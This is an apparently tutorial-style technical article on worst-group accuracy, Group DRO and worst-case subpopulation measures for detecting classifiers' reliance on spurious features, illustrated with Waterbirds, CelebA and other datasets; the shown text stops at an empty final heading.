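# Worst-group accuracy and bias-sensitivity measures: testing whether a model relies on spurious features

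## What are spurious features, groups and distribution shifts?

Worst-group accuracy and bias-sensitivity measures are two ways of testing whether a machine-learning model relies on spurious features. A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and may not predict it elsewhere. A classifier (a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels) can reach a high average score by using such a feature, but fail on inputs where that feature predicts the wrong label. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes pneumonia image classifiers that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. This problem is also called shortcut learning or dataset bias.

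Much of the research has used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Both are still used as benchmarks, for example in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025). They are simple enough that we can explain most of the basic ideas by counting.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to study classifiers that rely on an image's background instead of the object. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They took bird photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes a species name and pixel-level outline for each bird. They labeled seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places photograph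 collection, using oceans and lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water, 95% of landbirds on land, and the rest of each on the other background.

Unlike the training set, the validation set (images held back for choosing training settings) and the test set have half of the birds of each type on each background, because the rare combinations would otherwise have too few images for a usable measurement.

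*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset for predicting facial attributes, with about 200,000 photographs of ten thousand celebrities. A professional labelling company marked forty attributes on every image, such as smiling or wearing eyeglasses, and no person appears in both the training and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues used one attribute, blond hair, as the label and another, male, as the spurious feature. The correlation between the two comes from the photographs collected and was not designed. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) notes that only one sentence describes how the company worked, and reports errors in the labels, so images are assigned to groups less reliably in CelebA than in Waterbirds.

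A group is a set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. (Some benchmarks define their groups differently.) Two labels and two feature values make four groups in each dataset, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
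| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The smallest groups barely affect average accuracy, the share of all examples that a model gets right. It equals the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set but got everything else right would score 98.8%. A model that misclassified every blond man in CelebA's training set but got everything else right would score 99.1%. Improvements on small groups also have little effect. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on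 land from 50% to 100% would raise the Waterbirds average by about 0.6 of a percentage point.

### How much a spurious feature is worth

The bird's anatomy and plumage are core features, meaning that they determine the label and keep doing so when the data change. The background does not determine the label, but it predicts the label very well in the training set. Waterbirds make up 23% of all training images, 85% of those with a water background (1,057 of 1,241) and 1.6% of those with a land background (56 of 3,554). In the test set, they make up 22% of the images with each background, so the background does not help predict the label there.

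Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put this into a formula. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$ (here the background), and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

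The left factor is the core features' contribution, which they assume is the same in training and test data. $P(y)$ is how common the label is. The middle factor is the spurious feature's contribution. It equals 1 when the attribute adds no information about the label beyond what the core features give, and differs from 1 when the attribute goes with some labels more than others. If we ignore the core features to simplify the calculation, a water background multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by 3.7 in the training set and by 1 in the test set.

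Gender is a weaker clue to hair color in CelebA than background is to bird type in Waterbirds. In CelebA's training images, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, compared with 15% of people overall. Knowing that a face is a man's is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, but knowing that it is a woman's doesn't help much in predicting hair color. Yang and colleagues measured the association between label and attribute with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and got 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA. By this measure the two datasets pose different problems, although results tables often list them side by side as though they were equivalent.

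Text has spurious features too. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions. In the training split that Sagawa and colleagues made, 76% of the pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one.

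Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy dataset of coloured shapes in which colour and shape are correlated during training. On new data where that correlation doesn't hold, a model that relies on colour will do well if the label is colour but badly if the label is shape, even though the images are the same.

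### Aligned examples, conflicting examples and the shift level

An example is aligned if the spurious feature points to the correct label, and conflicting if it points to a wrong one. *Learning from Failure* (2020) calls these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", and tests on several versions of each dataset with different shares of aligned examples. The shift level, ρ, is the share of aligned examples in a dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, 4,555 of 4,795 images are aligned, so ρ is 95%. In the test set, ρ is 50%. If ρ were below 50%, the background would point to the wrong label more often than the correct one.

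These terms do not fit CelebA well. If "woman" is taken to predict blond and "man" non-blond, ρ in the training set is only 55%, and the largest group, non-blond women, consists of conflicting examples. Yet gender is informative about hair colour, since 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men are. A single ρ works as a summary when the feature agrees with the label about equally often in every class. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to meet this condition, but CelebA does not meet it, so it is safer to describe CelebA by its four groups.

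### Why standard training picks the feature up

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits a model to minimise its average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n$ for the number of training examples. Nothing in the formula separates core from spurious features. Any feature that lowers the average loss is useful, especially if it does so early and easily. In Li and colleagues' account, the model usually fits the aligned examples first, using the spurious feature. Once it classifies them correctly and confidently, their loss is nearly flat and provides little training signal to push the model towards the core features. The model then memorises the few conflicting examples one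 by one, which does not help it classify new conflicting examples.

A simulation broadly supports this account. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) generated 3,000 training points, each with 100 noisy core numbers that encode the label and 100 spurious numbers that agree with it in 90% of cases. They made the core numbers much noisier than the spurious ones. Models large enough to fit every training point did very well on new aligned examples and poorly on new conflicting ones, even though the training objective gave the rare groups extra weight. Smaller models had low error on both. The larger models' disadvantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, and also when they set the share of aligned examples to 50%. So, in this setup at least, greater size does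 harm only when the spurious feature agrees with the label most of the time and is less noisy than the core features.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used or tested on. We can treat the training data as a mixture of groups, $P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the data. In a subpopulation shift, the shares change to $\beta_g$ but each $P_g$ stays the same. For example, waterbirds on land might become more or less common but look the same as before.

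**Changed group proportions.** Suppose half of the new pictures have a water background, instead of about a quarter, while the share of waterbirds among pictures with a given background stays the same. The accuracy of a classifier that used only the background would fall from 95% to 92%. Wiles and colleagues call this type of shift low-data drift, because it usually affects feature values that the model rarely saw in training. Yang and colleagues distinguish rare feature values from rare labels, which they treat as a separate shift called class imbalance.

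**A changed or reversed link between feature and label.** If ρ falls from 95% to 50%, the background-only classifier's accuracy also falls to 50%. If the link reverses and ρ is 5%, its accuracy is 5%. This is still a subpopulation shift, since only the group shares have changed. Wiles and colleagues point out that, with one label and one other attribute, the data depend on how common each attribute value is, $p(a)$, and on how likely each label is given that value, $p(y \mid a)$. The half-water example changed only $p(a)$, whereas a broken or reversed link changes $p(y \mid a)$, the relationship that a model relying on the background has learned.

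**Examples of a kind never seen in training.** A group can be absent from the training data but appear later, such as waterbirds against a desert background. No reweighting of the training groups can produce such data. In BAR, a dataset of human actions that *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes, the training images pair climbing with rock walls and diving with underwater scenes, and the test images show the actions in other places. Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, has training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. Adding a few examples of the missing group to the training set turns this kind of shift into a change in proportions. The BAR experiments in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* first move 5% of the test images into the training set, so the previously unseen locations become rare ones.

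Real datasets mix these kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues class Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, because most of its images show landbirds and most have land backgrounds. Distinguishing the kinds still matters, because progress on one may not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets by worst-group accuracy (a model's lowest accuracy on any group). The methods gave consistent gains over standard training under spurious correlations and class imbalance, small gains under attribute imbalance, and almost none where the attribute was new.

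### Why an ordinary test set cannot reveal reliance

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the collected data and measure average accuracy on it. Apart from random variation, this test set has the same group proportions as the training set, and so the same ρ.

When ρ is 100%, no test of this type can tell a spurious rule from the intended one, however large the test set is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with images of stars and moons. At least three rules solve both the training set and a test set drawn the same way: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by the object's position in the image. People go by shape, but a standard neural network trained on the images went by position, and its test score did not reveal this. Only images that break one of the coincidences, for instance by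 randomising the size of the objects, would rule out one of the rules.

When ρ is 95%, the test set contains evidence that a model relies on the spurious feature, but average accuracy does not show it. For example, two models could each make 144 mistakes on 4,795 new images in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, 240 of them conflicting. Model A uses the birds and misclassifies 3% of the images in every group. Model B relies on the background, so it gets every aligned image right and 60% of the conflicting images in each group wrong. Both score 97.0%, and testing on more images in the same proportions would only estimate that average more precisely. CelebA's actual test set has the same weakness. Only 180 of its 19,962 images show blond men, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose 0.9 percentage points of average accuracy.

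On the balanced Waterbirds test set, model A would have an average accuracy of 97% and model B 70%. But when Sagawa and colleagues report an average for Waterbirds, they weight each group by its share of the training set so that the figure describes data like the training data. With those weights, model B's average is 97% again.

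## How is worst-group accuracy defined and computed?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of a model's accuracies on the separate groups. To compute it, we sort the test examples into groups, find the share of each group that the model classifies correctly, and keep the smallest share. In the notation of *NeuronTune* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce reliance on spurious features without group labels,

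$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$. The model doesn't get the group labels at test time. Only the person scoring it needs them.

The formula requires test examples from every group, but some datasets have no examples of one group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Out of Spuriousity*, 2024) had this problem with ISIC, a dataset of skin images that a model must classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, but no malignant image does. To create the missing group, they digitally added patches to some malignant images, away from the lesion. A model with standard training had an average accuracy of 86.9% and a WGA of 34.4%.

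### A worked example

Suppose a bird classifier has the following accuracies. The numbers are invented, but the shares are close to those in the Waterbirds training set.

| Group | Share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 65% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its share:

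$$0.73 \times 99 + 0.22 \times 96 + 0.04 \times 80 + 0.01 \times 65 = 97.2\%$$

Group-balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the four accuracies, is 85%. WGA is 65%.

All three scores come from the same predictions and differ only in how much weight each group gets. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1% in the average, 25% in group-balanced accuracy and 100% in WGA. We can therefore think of each score as the model's accuracy on a dataset whose group proportions match these weights.

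### Why no mixture of the groups can score lower

WGA is the lowest accuracy that a subpopulation shift can produce. To prove this, let $A_g$ be the model's accuracy on group $g$, and suppose that new data contain the groups in proportions $q_g$, which are non-negative and add up to 1. A random example comes from group $g$ with probability $q_g$, and the model then classifies it correctly with probability $A_g$. Accuracy on the new data is therefore a weighted mean of the group accuracies:

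$$\mathrm{Acc}_q(f) = \sum_{g} q_g A_g$$

No $A_g$ is smaller than the minimum, $A_{\min}$, so

$$\sum_g q_g A_g \;\geq\; A_{\min} \sum_g q_g = A_{\min}$$

Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least the worst-group accuracy, and the two are equal when the worst group makes up all of the data. So the lowest accuracy over all possible mixtures is the worst-group accuracy.

In the example, accuracy is 85% when the four groups are the same size. It falls to 77.5% when the two groups of conflicting examples make up 40% each and the other two 10% each. If every image shows a waterbird on land, accuracy is 65%, the lowest that any proportions can give. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) similarly interprets WGA as an indication of how a model performs when the test data are heavily skewed towards the hardest group.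 Few real datasets will be that skewed, so WGA is better understood as a lower bound on accuracy than as a prediction of it. WGA computed on a finite test set only estimates this bound.

The proof assumes that only the groups' shares change, while the mix of examples within each group stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the waterbirds on land are gulls, which the model classifies correctly 70% of the time, and 20% are ducks, which it classifies correctly 45% of the time, so its accuracy on the group is 65%. If new data have 20% gulls and 80% ducks, accuracy on the group falls to 50%, below the supposed floor, even though the model and the definition of the group have not changed.

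*Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also reports tests on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species inside the minority group, where most of the existing training methods lost a notable amount of WGA. One of them, PDE, had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its WGA dropped by about 34.7% on the changed data. We could restore the guarantee by making each species its own group, but the groups would be much smaller.

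### Group DRO, the training method behind the measure

WGA in its current form comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who used it to evaluate a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Distributionally robust optimisation minimises a model's worst expected loss over a set of possible test distributions, called the uncertainty set. This set often includes every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues note that such a set covers many kinds of shift but can make models too pessimistic because it includes implausible distributions. They instead used prior knowledge of the spurious feature to define groups, and let the uncertainty set contain every mixture of those groups.

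The proof above works for losses too, with a maximum in place of the minimum. The worst loss over all mixtures is therefore the highest group loss, and Group DRO minimises that:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. Earlier papers had proposed the same objective for changes in label frequencies and data sources, and Sagawa and colleagues studied it in large neural networks trained on data with spurious features.

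Their algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step, it picks a group at random, draws an example from it, and multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on that example. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain more influence on training.

The highest loss and the lowest accuracy can belong to different groups, because loss also depends on how confident the model's predictions are. Training still uses loss because it requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and accuracy doesn't.

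In Sagawa and colleagues' first experiments, Group DRO helped much on only one of three datasets. Their networks were large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, so models with standard training had at least 99.9% accuracy on every training group. These models' test WGA was 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Since the training loss was already close to zero in every group, Group DRO had almost nothing to reduce. Its test WGA was 76.9% on Waterbirds, but still 41.1% on CelebA and only 66.4% on MultiNLI.

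Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. With a large penalty on parameter size, WGA on CelebA was 37.8% for standard training and 86.7% for Group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The table shows the results after a wider search over training settings, in which Sagawa and colleagues used WGA on the validation set to choose when to stop training.

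| Dataset | Average, standard training | Average, Group DRO | WGA, standard training | WGA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO gained between 11 and 41 percentage points of WGA and lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the measure is still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses WGA as its primary metric and also reports average accuracy. However, reported baselines for standard training on Waterbirds vary widely. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives 64.9%, and Le and colleagues got 74.9% with a ResNet-50, the type of image network that Sagawa and colleagues had used. Sagawa and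 colleagues got 21.3% with the strong penalty and 6.7% after a single pass through the training data. A method's improvement over "standard training" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline's settings.

### Variants that group the examples differently

**Conflicting-example accuracy** is the accuracy on all conflicting examples pooled together, which in the worked example are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land. It is 77% if landbirds on water are four times as common as waterbirds on land, and 72.5% if the two groups are equally common. Both figures are well above the 65% accuracy for waterbirds on land because pooling averages the harder group with the easier one.

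**Minority-group accuracy** is accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples. Which group this is depends only on the data, while the group that sets the WGA can also depend on the model. Both measures are 65% in the worked example. They usually agree for models trained with the standard method, because these models tend to do worst on the rarest group.

Worst-group accuracy can differ from accuracy on the rarest group once a training method has raised the latter. On CelebA, Le and colleagues found that Group DRO correctly classified 88.7% of blond men, the rarest group, but only 86.7% of non-blond women, the largest group in the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore 86.7%.

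The choice of groups can reverse the ranking of methods. Le and colleagues also formed groups from hair colour and the attribute "young", and compared standard training, Group DRO and their own method, PruSC, which removes part of a trained network. Group DRO had used gender groups in training, while PruSC had used no group labels.

| Method | Minority-group accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.2% | 88.2% |
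| Group DRO | 89.8% | 85.7% |
| PruSC | 90.5% | 82.0% |

PruSC has the highest minority-group accuracy of the three but the lowest worst-group accuracy (WGA). Both methods were more accurate than standard training on the rarest group but less accurate on some other group, which minority-group accuracy does not measure.

**Worst-region accuracy** is the usual measure for the satellite images in WILDS, a benchmark of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. The model classifies each image as one of 62 types of building or land use. The groups are five world regions, each containing images with many different labels. Grouping the worked example by background alone in the same way would give accuracies of 98.5% on land and 93.5% on water, so worst-group accuracy would be 93.5%. This would hide the model's accuracy on waterbirds on land, because landbirds far outnumber them there.

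Grouping by region is a sensible way to check whether a model works acceptably everywhere. Africa and Oceania each supply only about 2% of the training images, so a model can easily perform poorly on them. But this grouping is a weak test of whether the model uses region as a shortcut for predicting the label. Testing that would require a separate accuracy for each combination of region and land use, and with 62 land-use labels and five regions there would be up to 310 groups.

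**Several spurious features** can be combined in at least two ways. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) forms groups from the label and all the features jointly:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{(y, a_1, \dots, a_M) \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_{(y, a_1, \dots, a_M)})$$

The UrbanCars test set has two types of car, two types of background and two types of accompanying object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Their combinations form eight groups, and the worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group.

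Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, take one attribute at a time. Each attribute is binary, as is the label, so they get four groups per attribute. They find the worst of the four and then average over the set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \min_{g} \, a_{A,g}$$

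where $a_{A,g}$ is accuracy on group $g$ for attribute $A$. By this measure TabPFN, a model pretrained for predictions from tables, scored 47.9% on average across five datasets, compared with 73.8% for the mean over groups.

The averaged version is no longer a lower bound on every group's accuracy. For standard training on CelebA, Le and colleagues report a separate WGA for each of six attributes: 48.5% for gender, 42.3% for having no beard, 79.0% for heavy makeup, 79.1% for lipstick, 88.2% for youth and 87.1% for pale skin. Kim and colleagues' formula would average these to 70.7%, even though the model gets fewer than half of the examples right in at least one group.

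Joint groups would give a worst-group accuracy of 42.3% or less on the same test images. Each larger group's accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of the joint groups within it, so at least one of those joint groups must have an accuracy no higher than the larger group's. The drawback is that six binary attributes and a binary label make 128 joint groups, many of which would have few or no test images.

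### Which average accompanies it

Papers usually report worst-group accuracy beside an average, which depends on the group proportions. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. An unweighted average over the test images and group-balanced accuracy, which weights all groups equally, each give different values.

For example, suppose a model's accuracy is 99.5% on landbirds on land, 85% on landbirds on water, 65% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water. Its WGA is 65%, however the groups are weighted. Its average accuracy is 97.5% when weighting the groups by their share of the training set, 89.5% over the whole test set and 86.1% when weighting the groups equally. The test-set average is higher than the equally weighted one because the test set has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds.

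Different group weights probably explain why published average accuracies for standard training on Waterbirds differ. The average is 97.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' wider search and 90.7% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, although the WGAs are only about a point apart. A change of weights could produce the whole six-point difference, so the lower average doesn't necessarily indicate a worse model. The gap between average accuracy and WGA also differs, at 33 points in the first case and 26 in the second. CelebA avoids this problem because its official training and test sets have nearly the same group proportions.

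### The case for a mean instead of a minimum

Some researchers prefer group-balanced accuracy. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, call it adjusted accuracy and use it to work out which groups a dataset needs more examples of. They prefer it because their method calculates how accuracy responds to small changes in the groups' shares of the training data, which requires a smooth function. WGA is a minimum, so it is not smooth where one group replaces another as the worst. In the worked example, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 65% to 80% raises WGA by 15 points. Beyond 80%, landbirds on water become the worst group and WGA stops rising. Group-balanced accuracy rises throughout, by a quarter of a point for every point gained on waterbirds on land. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the two measures led to similar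 choices of data, so their results don't suggest that one is the better target.

A stronger argument for the mean is that WGA depends on only one group. If accuracy on landbirds on water in the worked example fell from 80% to 65%, WGA would stay at 65% and average accuracy would drop only from 97.2% to 96.6%, but group-balanced accuracy would drop from 85% to 81.3%. Le and colleagues note that the largest groups in CelebA dominate the average, so average accuracy and WGA together can still hide declines in other groups. They therefore also report accuracy on a test set in which the attribute and the label are uncorrelated.

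WGA also depends on the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) presents image datasets with $K$ classes and $K$ styles, and therefore $K^2$ groups. If we treat the group accuracies as independent draws from one distribution, the expected minimum falls as $K$ grows, while the expected mean stays the same. If accuracies are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, for example, the expected minimum is 84% for four groups and 80.2% for a hundred. WGAs from datasets with very different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable. As a compromise, the paper suggests top-M worst-group accuracy, which uses the M groups with the lowest accuracy. Averaging the lowest two in the worked example gives 72.5%.

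But a mean can hide the failure that these tests are meant to find. Group accuracies of 99%, 99%, 99% and 43% have a mean of 85%, the same as in the worked example. A classifier that looks only at the background gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong, so its group-balanced accuracy is 50% and its WGA is 0%. A classifier that guesses at random between the two labels also has a group-balanced accuracy of 50%, but its WGA is 50%. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for comparing methods of reducing visual bias, describes reporting WGA alongside average group accuracy as common practice. This seems the safest choice when there is room for only two numbers.

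## What if the possible shifts are not a short list of groups?

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all mixtures of the listed groups. The four combinations of bird and background are easy to list, but many attributes don't divide into a few groups. Age is continuous, and the patients of two hospitals can differ in age, race, medical history and treatment at once. To find the worst-case accuracy over such shifts, we first have to decide which shifts to include.

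For a model $f$ with loss $\ell$ and an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ (the test distributions we choose to consider), the worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

where $\sup$ stands for the highest value over the set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate, and worst-case accuracy is 1 minus the worst-case loss. A set that contains only the original distribution gives ordinary accuracy. The set of all mixtures of the groups gives WGA. A set that contains every possible distribution gives 0% for any model that ever makes a mistake, because one of those distributions consists entirely of that mistake.

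Adding distributions to the set can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it the same. Worst-case accuracy is therefore always relative to a set of distributions, and two scores are comparable only if they use the same set.

### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, replace the list of groups with a minimum size. The evaluator chooses some covariates $Z$ (recorded variables such as age, region or the label itself) and a share $\alpha$. The uncertainty set then contains every distribution $Q_Z$ that could be a part of the data making up at least that share:

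$$P_Z = a\,Q_Z + (1-a)\,Q'_Z \quad \text{for some } a \geq \alpha$$

Here $P_Z$ is the distribution of the covariates in the data and $Q'_Z$ is the remainder. The distribution of losses among examples with the same covariates does not change.

Let $\mu(z)$ be the model's expected loss on examples with $Z = z$. To find the worst subpopulation, we rank the values of $Z$ by $\mu$ and take the highest until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the data. The worst-case loss $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu$ over this tail. Finance has the same quantity under the name conditional value-at-risk, where it measures the average of an investment's worst outcomes. It also has a form that is easier to compute:

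$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The minimum occurs when $\eta$ is the cut-off that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest.

Take the bird classifier from the worked example, with error rates of 1% on landbirds on land, 4% on waterbirds on water, 20% on landbirds on water and 35% on waterbirds on land. If $Z$ is the combination of label and background, the worst cases are:

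| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All the data | 97.2% |
| 20% | All conflicting examples, plus waterbirds on water | 91.3% |
| 5% | All conflicting examples | 77.0% |
| 1% | Waterbirds on land | 65.0% |

For $\alpha$ = 5%, the tail contains waterbirds on land (1% of the data) and landbirds on water (4%), so its error rate is $(1 \times 35 + 4 \times 20)/5 = 23\%$. The formula gives the same result with a cut-off of 20%, since $20 + (0.01 \times 15)/0.05 = 23$. As $\alpha$ falls, the score moves from average accuracy to WGA.

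An evaluator who can't settle on a share can instead set the highest acceptable loss. Li, Namkoong and Xia define $\alpha^*$ as the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, and call it a certificate of robustness. A smaller $\alpha^*$ is better. If we accept error rates up to 10%, $\alpha^*$ for the bird classifier is about 16%, so accuracy is at least 90% on every subpopulation that makes up at least 16% of the data and differs from the rest only in label and background.

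The choice of $Z$ matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$. If $Z$ included the whole image and its label, the expected loss would be 1 for each image the classifier gets wrong and 0 for the rest. For any classifier with an error rate of at least 2%, the worst 2% of the data would then consist only of mistakes, so all such classifiers would have the same worst-case accuracy of 0%. Averaging the loss over examples that share a few chosen covariates avoids this.

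### Estimating the tail

With four groups, we can estimate $\mu$ by counting mistakes in each. With a continuous covariate, hardly any two examples have the same value, so we observe individual losses but never the expected loss. Li, Namkoong and Xia fill the gap with a regression and a procedure called cross-fitting, which never uses an example to fit the regression that ranks it:

1. Divide the evaluation data into several equal parts, or folds, and set one aside.
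2. On the other folds, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss from $Z$, and find the cut-off above which the highest share $\alpha$ of its predictions lie.
3. On the fold set aside, compute the tail average of the predicted losses.
4. In the same fold, mark the examples whose predicted loss reaches the cut-off. Add up their actual losses minus their predicted losses, divide by $\alpha$ times the number of examples in the fold, and add the result to the tail average.
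5. Repeat for every fold and average the estimates.

Suppose there are 1,000 evaluation examples and $\alpha$ is 10%. The regressions mark 100 examples, each with a predicted error rate of about 30%, but the model gets 36 of them wrong. The tail average of the predictions is 30% and the correction adds 6 points, so the estimate is 36%.

When the marked examples make up exactly a share $\alpha$, as here, the corrected estimate is their actual error rate. The regression then affects the estimate only through which examples it marks. If it ranks examples badly, the marked ones will on average be easier than the true worst subpopulation, and the estimate will be too optimistic.

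The method also gives a confidence interval, $\hat\omega \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for 95% confidence, where $\hat\omega$ is the estimate and $n$ the number of examples. The variance has one part for the spread of the predictions above the cut-off and another for the correction:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\left(\max(\hat\mu(Z) - \hat q,\, 0)\right) + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(Z) \geq \hat q\}\,(\ell - \hat\mu(Z))\right)$$

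Here $\hat\mu$ is the regression, $\hat q$ is the cut-off, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for marked examples and 0 for the rest. In the example, the first part is close to zero, and the interval is about 36% ± 9.5 points. With $\alpha$ at 5% and the same error rates, the margin would be ± 13.4 points. The correction makes the interval valid in large samples, even if the regression approaches the true $\mu$ more slowly than an ordinary average approaches its mean.

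Li, Namkoong and Xia tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They let $Z$ include every feature the models used. A linear regression, the simplest of the four models, did about as well as the other three at every subpopulation size down to 5%, which supports using it. But all four did much worse on small subpopulations, with losses up to six times the average.

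They also compared four image classifiers on the satellite images from WILDS. On images from before 2014, all four had accuracies of 59% to 61%, and the one with the lowest average loss was not the most robust. A model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, had much lower losses on small subpopulations. It was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa, while the others had 51% to 53% overall and 31% to 33% in Africa. So the researchers could have used the worst-case estimate to pick the best model from the older data alone. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one comparison of four models, and they included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust.

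### Holding part of the world fixed

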